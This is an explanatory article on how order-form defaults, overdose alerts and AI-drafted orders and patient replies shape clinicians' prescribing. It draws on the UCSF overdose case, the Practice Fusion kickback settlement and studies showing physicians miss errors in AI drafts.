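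*Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*, Salber's 2015 review of the book, describes how a pharmacist asked the resident who had written the order to change the dose to 160 mg. The resident typed 160, but the unit field defaulted to the last unit used, mg/kg, so she ordered 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed.

One tablet contains 160 mg, so the order called for one tablet per kilogram. The boy got 38½ tablets, which means he must have weighed about 38.5 kg, just under the 40 kg limit. The total was

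160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg = 38.5 tablets.

He also received nearly 31 grams of sulfamethoxazole, the other ingredient. Some accounts round the count to 39 tablets or describe a 39-fold overdose. Accounts also differ on who entered the dose. The eye surgeons' magazine EyeWorld says the pharmacist prescribed it, but then says the physician signed the order and closed the alert, which fits Salber's version. EyeWorld also says mg/kg was the default for children under 40 kg, while Salber says it carried over from the earlier order. Both could be true, because the weight rule would explain why the earlier order was in mg/kg.

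The error then had to pass several people and machines.

| Check | Could compare the dose with | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | The dose she meant to order | Signed without noticing the unit |
| Overdose alert | The recommended range | Appeared, and the resident closed it |
| Pharmacist | The dose he had asked for | Let the new order through |
| Dispensing robot | The order | Prepared the tablets as ordered |
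| Nurse | Her experience | Doubted the dose but gave it |
| Barcode scan | The order | Confirmed the number of tablets |

The alert was correct, but the resident had a long list of tasks and sick patients waiting, and according to EyeWorld she took it for another irrelevant warning. In WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, Wachter says physicians get 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month. The resident dismissed the alert but accepted the wrong unit on the same order. Automation bias explains at most why she accepted the unit, and she may just not have looked at it.

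The nurse had the clearest sign that something was wrong, since the tablets filled half a cup. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought the dose seemed like a lot and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on a tablet, which confirmed the number, and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She had worked at the hospital for only ten months and, Salber adds, was covering a ward she didn't know. The boy might have objected, but his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

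This is a nearly pure commission error. The nurse had evidence in her hand that contradicted the software, and she looked for an explanation that would make the software right. Wachter thinks people defer to technology because "we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are".

The staff discovered the error when the boy later felt anxious, confused and numb all over, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but recovered.

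Six checks give strong protection only if they are independent. Suppose a hospital has four checks and each misses one wrong dose in ten. If they are independent, one wrong dose in 10,000 gets past all four. But if three of them only compare the tablets with the order, they can't detect a wrong order, and one wrong dose in ten reaches the patient. The UCSF robot and barcode scanner both made only this comparison. They worked perfectly, and the scan probably made matters worse by reassuring the nurse.

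The same hospital's medical director for IT had recently published a warning about this kind of error. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013), a commentary from March 2013, discusses a 17-month-old girl at an emergency department whose weight a nurse had entered as 25 kilograms instead of 25 pounds (11.3 kg). The software calculated the dose from that weight, and the girl took four doses of an antibiotic, each about twice the right amount. Her mother, a medical student, spotted the mistake in the discharge papers. Bokser argues that a doctor who had to write "25 kilograms" by hand might have realised it couldn't be the weight of the toddler in front of her.

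Bokser recommends scales that display only kilograms, and an alert as soon as someone enters an implausible weight. Both would stop the error before anything else depended on it. The equivalent for the Septra order would have been a unit field that cleared whenever the prescriber changed the number, so that the resident had to choose between mg and mg/kg. Athenahealth's form does something similar when it clears the quantity after the prescriber changes the unit.

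A hard stop for enormous doses would also have worked. The hard stop in Penn's warfarin trial blocked an order that some patients needed, but hardly any patient could need 39 times the usual dose of an antibiotic.

### Who reviews the values?

Federal rules for hospitals that take part in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, allow a hospital to use order sets only if its medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders have reviewed and approved them. The sets must be consistent with national guidelines, and the same people must review them periodically. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, also publishes guidelines for designing standard order sets.

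In practice, this usually means a committee of doctors, nurses and pharmacists. The committee can judge whether pneumonia patients should get five days of an antibiotic or seven. It is less likely to consider what happens to the unit field when a resident retypes a dose, because that is a software setting and doesn't appear in any order set. The federal rule doesn't mention such settings or set an interval for reviews.

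Clinicians' own saved favourites may escape review altogether, because no committee is likely to see them.

A default that was right when a committee approved it can become wrong as the evidence changes. Nine of the Pennsylvania reports mentioned a default that no longer matched practice. That is probably an undercount, because staff who follow an outdated default are doing what everyone around them does, so nobody reports an error. The agency's analysts suggest reviewing defaults regularly and making it easy to tell values the user typed from values the software supplied.

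In *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks*, Rishi Agrawal prefers leaving medications unticked, which would reduce the need for review. But this also gives up the benefits of a default, which may outweigh the risks for a treatment that nearly every patient should get.

Hospitals could look for bad defaults in their own order records. If clinicians change a preset value most of the time, it probably doesn't suit their patients. A value that nobody changes may still be wrong, because clinicians keep defaults for reasons that have little to do with whether they are right, so someone has to review a sample of charts to check those values. A search for doses many times above the recommended maximum would find errors like the one at UCSF, including those that a nurse or pharmacist caught in time.

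Vendors also share responsibility, and MEDITECH argues that they must make defaults easy to edit. This helps a clinician who disagrees with a value, but not one who hasn't seen it. It would not have helped the resident at UCSF, who could already have changed the unit with little effort.

### A prompt paid for by an opioid maker

All of these errors were accidents, but Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that supplied record software to medical practices, deliberately sold influence over what doctors saw on the screen. It admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid company in exchange for using its software to influence prescribing. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that the company had agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations.

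The opioid company had paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million to help design an alert about managing patients' pain, with the aim of selling more of its extended-release opioids. Prosecutors said Practice Fusion had made similar arrangements with other drug companies, letting them choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared and in some cases write the text. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty later in 2020 to charges that included paying Practice Fusion.

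The settlement does not establish how many prescriptions the alert changed. The legal case didn't depend on that, because American law forbids payments of this kind whether or not they affect prescribing. Doctors often dismiss alerts, so the effect each time the alert appeared may have been tiny. But it appeared in a great many practices, so even a tiny effect could have led to many more opioid prescriptions.

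It is also unclear who would have caught it. Small practices rarely have a committee to review what their software displays, and the federal rule on order sets applies to hospitals. Doctors who disagreed with the alert could ignore it, but nothing on the screen showed that a drug company had paid for it. A sponsored default would be even harder to detect, because a preset tablet quantity looks like part of the form, whereas a doctor who sees an alert at least knows that somebody wants them to consider something.

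### Should hospitals tell clinicians?

Hospitals also change defaults to influence prescribing, and in most of the early opioid studies they did so without telling the clinicians. Their aims were very different from Purdue's, but the clinicians knew just as little about the influence. The objection is that a hidden default steers people who are supposed to use their own judgement. A doctor is professionally and often legally responsible for each order she signs. If the hospital sets a default to make her prescribe less and hopes she won't notice, it is using her signature to carry out a policy she never agreed to.

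The usual reply is that somebody has to decide what the form shows when it opens. The old default of 30 tablets influenced doctors too, and doctors given a blank field tend to write the quantity they are used to. If the hospital will influence prescribing whatever it does, it may as well choose the value that is best for patients.

This reply is a convincing defence of having defaults, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret. The form has to open in some way, but the hospital doesn't have to hide the reason. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein borrow a publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government shouldn't adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. Most hospitals could easily defend a default of 10 tablets, but Practice Fusion could not have defended its alert to the doctors who saw it.

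Prescriptions fell after the announced change in San Francisco too, so the fear that clinicians would override a default they knew about is a weak reason for secrecy. Researchers have a better reason not to announce a change during a trial, because the announcement could itself alter prescribing and they would no longer be measuring the effect of the default alone. That reason no longer applies once the trial ends, and they can tell the clinicians.

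Secrecy also creates a safety problem. Suppose a doctor treating patients with cancer pain relies on the form opening with 30 tablets. If the hospital lowers the number to 10 overnight without telling her, she may sign as usual and send a patient home with a third of the tablets he needs. She would have caught the mistake if she had read the field, but she had no reason to check it before the change.

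## What happens when AI drafts the order or the reply?

AI tools now prepare orders for clinicians to sign, but nobody seems to have published how often clinicians accept those orders, correct them or miss errors in them. The closest evidence comes from AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In most pilots, clinicians used at most a fifth of the drafts. In a simulation where doctors had to review the drafts, they missed about two-thirds of the serious errors.

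### From a conversation to a queued order

Many hospitals already use ambient software, which records a visit through a microphone and drafts the clinician's note. In February 2026, two large American electronic health record vendors extended it to orders. Oracle (2026) announced that its Clinical AI Agent would draft orders for laboratory tests, scans, new and refilled prescriptions, and follow-up appointments. Epic released a similar feature, AI Charting, the same week (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*). Epic's software runs in more than 42% of American acute care hospitals, according to Healthcare Dive.

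Suppose a doctor tells a patient with diabetes that she wants to check his haemoglobin A1c. The software records the conversation, drafts the note, detects that she has mentioned a test and queues an order for it. In Epic's version, according to its *AI for Clinicians* page, the doctor then verifies the order, edits it if necessary and signs it. These are pended orders, like the refill requests that support staff prepare, but software prepares them.

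Microsoft's DAX Copilot, an ambient tool that works with Epic's records, can leave more of the work to the doctor. According to Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic*, the software marks the "Orders" tab with a dot when it detects a possible order and lists each suggestion as a numbered row of text. In the basic version, the doctor copies that text into the record's search box and finds the order herself. If the hospital has connected the two systems, the record software receives each suggestion and matches it to an available order so the doctor can place it quickly. Microsoft calls the suggestions "memory aids", which fairly describes the basic version because the doctor still has to choose an order, but the connected version is closer to a default.

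### What the doctor didn't say

An order needs more detail than people usually give in conversation. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a system that asks the clinician a question when a spoken order is incomplete. By its criteria, a medication order needs the drug's name, the dose, and the frequency or route. A laboratory order needs a specific test, and a scan needs the type of imaging and the body part. Phrases that work well with a patient, such as "water pill", "some labs" or "a scan of the lower area", don't meet these criteria.

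When a doctor leaves out a detail of an order, software can ask for it, leave the field blank or fill it in. Oracle's agent fills it in from the patient's past orders, the physician's saved favourites and the organisation's ordering preferences. Old defaults can therefore carry over into AI drafts. If a doctor says only that she'll prescribe Cipro for a sinus infection, the draft might take the duration from a favourite she saved years ago, even if that number of days is wrong.

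A queued prescription can mix details the doctor spoke a few minutes ago with details she never considered. She should find it fairly easy to spot an error in the details she spoke, because she knows what she meant. But a number of tablets or refills that the software added is much more like a preset value on an ordinary form, and she may keep it for the same reasons.

The queue can also omit an order. If the doctor mentions three tests and the software catches two, she has to remember the third while looking at a list that seems complete. Before these tools existed, she had no such list and had to go through the visit in her head.

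### How accurate are the queued orders?

Oracle describes its drafts as "highly accurate" but gives no figure. Epic told Healthcare Dive that clinicians must review suggested orders before placing them. It also said that the company and its customers track measures such as how many changes clinicians make to drafts. Epic and its customers therefore have the data to calculate edit rates, but they do not appear to have published them for orders.

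Hospitals have reported little beyond impressions of AI drafting. A Stanford doctor told Becker's Hospital Review that ambient orders were not yet consistently useful there. Most published research on ambient tools concerns the time and effort clinicians spend on notes, according to a study quoted in TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. The study's researchers call for work on patient outcomes and unintended effects.

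Outside hospitals, researchers have tested order extraction in a public competition, described in *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (2025). Teams built software to list the orders in a conversation between a doctor and a patient. For each order, the software had to give a description, a type, the reason and the lines of the conversation it came from. It also had to leave out drugs that the patient was already taking unless the doctor explicitly renewed them. One team used an openly available Llama 4 model with a single worked example and averaged 37.8 out of 100 across four scores. An entry could lose marks for a badly worded reason while naming the right test, so the result doesn't mean that 62% of the orders were wrong. Commercial products also have access to the patient's record and may use better models. Still, the result suggests that the task may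 not be easy.

Errors in AI-drafted notes also hint at problems with the drafted orders, since both come from the same recording. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports on eight coders' review of clinicians' changes to the AI-drafted notes from 200 visits. Orders were the most frequently edited content, at 40.0%, followed by symptoms at 30.3% and prescriptions at 27.3%. Changes to style accounted for 7.2%. These figures aren't error rates, because some edits corrected factual errors while others added detail that a specialist would want or made a diagnosis sound more or less certain.

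In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a British survey from August 2025, 32% of the 141 general practitioners using an ambient tool said it made errors often or always. About 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. Errors were most common in consultations with several people in the room. Even so, 55% considered the notes better than their standard ones.

*Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a cardiology clinic that uses Epic's ambient tool in Dutch, describes errors in the tool's drafts. The software wrote the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg" (plant care) and turned the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. A doctor would notice either at once. The clinic also found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment. The line is grammatical and medically plausible,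 so a cardiologist who skims the note could easily sign it.

### Most drafted replies go unused

Researchers know far more about drafted replies to patients than about drafted orders. When a patient writes through a hospital's online portal, software drafts a reply, and the clinician can edit and send it or write her own. The draft is opt-in because nothing goes out unless she acts.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. Usage rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, as the health system refined the AI's instructions. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

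The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The 19.4% is presumably the share of answered messages whose reply started from a draft, because if it were a share of all messages, nearly every reply would have started from one. If so, clinicians used about 4% of the drafts.

Clinicians used drafts at similar rates in other pilots. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the 17.5% pilot, usage reached 35.8% in a later phase that also included nurses.

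The 20% figure in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* is an average of each clinician's own rate, so every clinician counts equally no matter how many messages they answered. Clinicians had drafts available for an average of 59.4 replies each and used 8.6 of them, or about 14% overall. In primary care, clinical pharmacists used drafts for 44% of their replies on average, compared with 15% for physicians and advanced practice providers and 11% for nurses. Pharmacists may get more questions with a standard answer, though the study had only eight of them in primary care.

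These rates are much lower than those for ticked orders. Penn's clinicians ordered the preselected hepatitis C test for about 80% of patients, but most clinicians in these pilots ignored the drafted replies. This is probably partly because a ticked test goes ahead unless the clinician objects, while a drafted reply is used only if she chooses it. A draft also saves less work than it seems to, because she has to read it, check it against the chart and fix it, when she might have answered in two lines. In a pilot by Tai-Seale and colleagues that Hu and colleagues review, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. Drafts can also add editing work, according to a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations covered in the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*.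 In New York, however, replies went out 6.76% faster with drafts.

When clinicians use a draft, they nearly always change it. In one pilot, they used 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, describes a near-universal need for edits before sending.

This looks reassuring because clinicians reject most of the AI's drafts and rewrite most of the rest, as careful reviewers would if the drafts were mediocre.

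### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

A simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) suggests that this picture is too optimistic. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how the researchers asked 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit AI drafts replying to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained serious errors:

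- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- Another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- The third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Depending on the flawed draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

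Physicians also edited drafts without correcting the errors in them. At least 65% missed each error, but at most 45% sent the draft unedited. So for every error, at least one physician in five edited the draft but left the error in place. A hospital that used edits to measure review would have counted those drafts as reviewed.

The study was small, and the physicians may have read less carefully than they would for a real patient because nobody was at risk. But they also knew they were supposed to be reviewing drafts and didn't have a full inbox waiting, which may have made them more careful. Every message came with a draft, so the study can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. Some probably would have. But without a draft, a doctor has to decide what is wrong with the child before replying, instead of starting from someone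 else's conclusion.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That explanation fits the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which students trusted wrong drug alerts from a system they believed to be accurate. If so, vigilance could fall further with better software, since a doctor who finds one error in every 200 drafts has less reason to keep looking than one who finds four in 18.

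### Why both results can be true

The pilots measured whether clinicians used the drafts, while Biro and colleagues measured how well doctors checked drafts they were asked to work on. A clinician can reject most drafts because they are too long or sound wrong, and still rush through the ones she keeps.

Suppose clinicians answer 1,000 messages, each with an AI draft, and 50 of the drafts contain a serious error. If they use 20% of the drafts regardless of quality, they start 10 replies from a draft with a serious error. If they miss two-thirds of those errors, about 7 patients get bad advice. If they use 80% of the drafts and still miss two-thirds of the errors, about 27 patients do.

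Clinicians probably discard bad drafts more often than good ones, which would lower both numbers. In the pilot where usage averaged 20%, some clinicians gave inaccuracy as a reason for not using the drafts. But they also complained about tone and relevance, and a polite, relevant draft can still be dangerous. The reply about a stomach bug must have read well enough, since most of the doctors let it through.

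Low usage has therefore limited the harm that poor checking could do, and hospitals are working to raise it. Refining the prompts in New York increased usage and may also have improved the medical content. But if a hospital only makes the drafts shorter and warmer, clinicians will use more of them and the drafts will contain no fewer errors.

The number of serious errors in real drafts is uncertain. In a simulated study of cancer patients' messages that Hu and colleagues review, about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent as written. Most of these studies tested GPT-4 or an older model, and current models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. Fewer mistakes would lower the 50 in the example but wouldn't help doctors find the errors that remain.

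Doctors may use queued orders more often than drafted replies. A doctor has usually just told the patient that she'll order the test, so she has already made the decision, and signing the queued order saves her from searching for the test and filling in several fields. The more often doctors use queued orders, the more it matters that they check them, and nobody has yet published a test like Biro's for orders.

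### When the AI keeps quiet

One proposed remedy is for the software to show only the advice that is likely to be right. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real hospital patients struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

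Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, the AI made at least one prediction the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. About half of the clinicians saw all the predictions. For the others, the software hid the marked ones and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. Clinicians in this second group had to confirm beforehand that a hidden prediction could have gone either way and that they should make their own assessment.

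The table shows how clinicians did on those difficult decisions.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a real condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatment and to leave more real conditions untreated. When the wrong advice was withheld, unnecessary treatment returned to its usual level, but clinicians still left real conditions untreated as often as when they had seen the advice. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the absence of advice about a condition to mean that the patient didn't have it, or that the conditions still on the screen came to mind more easily. Either would be close to an omission error.

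The overall fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in untreated conditions was. That rise was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, compared with 2 points among those who had. Experience may teach people how to interpret a lack of advice from the tool. However, the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two groups was significant, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

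A real system would probably do worse than the one in the experiment. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, and they also hid a few correct ones to make the tool more realistic. Real software can only estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will sometimes show a wrong one with high confidence.

Another remedy is to offer several options, each with conditions. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Chinese tool that sets out possible treatments, what doctors must find out before choosing each one, and what to do if it proves unsuitable. In an offline exercise, 250 physicians wrote treatment plans for difficult cases, some unaided, some with a reference search and some with the tool. A panel of senior doctors had listed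 what a good plan for each case should contain.

Physicians' plans scored 53.4 out of 100 unaided, 61.1 with the reference search and 66.3 with the tool, so about 60% of the gain came with the reference search alone. The tool's own plans scored 19 points higher than those physicians wrote with its help. The physicians apparently left out much that the panel wanted and the tool had supplied, which suggests that doctors can rely on an AI too little as well as too much.

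But plans score higher for mentioning the right considerations. Software does this without tiring, while a busy doctor may omit a point because it seems obvious. Some of the researchers work for the vendor, and no patients were treated using these plans. The study didn't test a version of the tool that gave a single recommendation, so it can't show that offering several options is safer.

### How an AI proposal differs from a fixed default

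An AI draft can depend on the patient's diagnosis, kidney function and past prescriptions, so it should be right more often than any preset quantity, which is the same for every patient. The 2013 order that gave a teenager 38½ antibiotic tablets might have been very different if the software had received the dose the pharmacist and the resident had agreed on.

A more accurate AI draft doesn't guarantee that fewer errors reach patients. Suppose a fixed default is wrong for 10% of patients and clinicians correct 60% of those errors, so 4% of patients get a bad order. If an AI draft is wrong for only 5% of patients, but clinicians trust it and correct just 20% of its errors, 4% still get a bad order. These numbers are invented, but studies of automation bias suggest that clinicians could easily correct a smaller share of errors as the software becomes more accurate.

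Variation also makes review harder. A hospital committee can read and approve every line of a pneumonia order set before anyone uses it, but it can't do the same for an order that software will draft from a future conversation. A small change to the prompt or the underlying model can also alter every future draft without anyone editing an order set, as the rise in usage in New York illustrates on a modest scale.

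A wrong fixed default also tends to leave a visible pattern. If an order form preselects the wrong dose, the same dose appears in hundreds of orders, and a pharmacist may notice it. An AI system can make a different mistake for each patient, and each mistake looks like an ordinary clinical decision to someone reading the chart later.

A committee can still test an AI tool on a fixed set of recorded visits and repeat the test after each update. It can also compare a sample of signed orders with the recordings. The number of edits, which Epic tracks, is less informative, because clinicians make few edits both when drafts are good and when they don't read them. The most direct measure would be to put known errors into drafts and count how many the clinicians catch, as Biro and colleagues did. Hospitals could do this only in a simulation or with a second check before anything reached a patient.

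Hospitals can avoid some of these difficulties by letting an algorithm choose the patients while people decide in advance what action to propose. In the trial by Parikh and colleagues, an algorithm identified patients with cancer who might benefit from palliative care, and the software proposed a referral that went ahead unless the clinician declined. A committee could review this default almost like any other, because the action was always the same and low in risk. It only had to check whether the algorithm picked suitable patients. When an AI also writes the prescription, someone has to check the drug, dose and duration as well.

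### What regulators expect of the clinician

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In September 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted the exemption narrowly. Software that listed options could qualify, but software that gave one specific answer generally could not. The agency gave automation bias as a reason, since a user who sees a single answer may accept it without considering alternatives.

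The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. Under its revised guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that makes a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Law firms' summaries differ on what happened to the earlier warning about automation bias. The condition about independent review comes from the statute, so the agency can't remove it through guidance.

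The change makes some sense, because when only one treatment is appropriate, a list has to include worse options to satisfy the rule, and a doctor might pick one. But somebody has to decide in advance that only one option is appropriate, and a list would have helped in the cases where the software gets that wrong. It is also unclear how the rule applies to a queued order. A tool that writes down what the doctor said arguably recommends nothing, but if it adds a dose she didn't mention, it is hard to argue that the dose isn't a recommendation.

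The statute's condition concerns whether a clinician *can* check the basis for the advice. The physicians in Biro's simulation could check, because they had the parent's message about the sick child in front of them, but three-quarters of them still missed the problem.

According to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*, Rhode Island requires a review of AI-drafted notes, and California requires a disclaimer on AI messages that no clinician has read. The California rule doesn't require a disclaimer if a doctor skims the message, misses an error and sends it.
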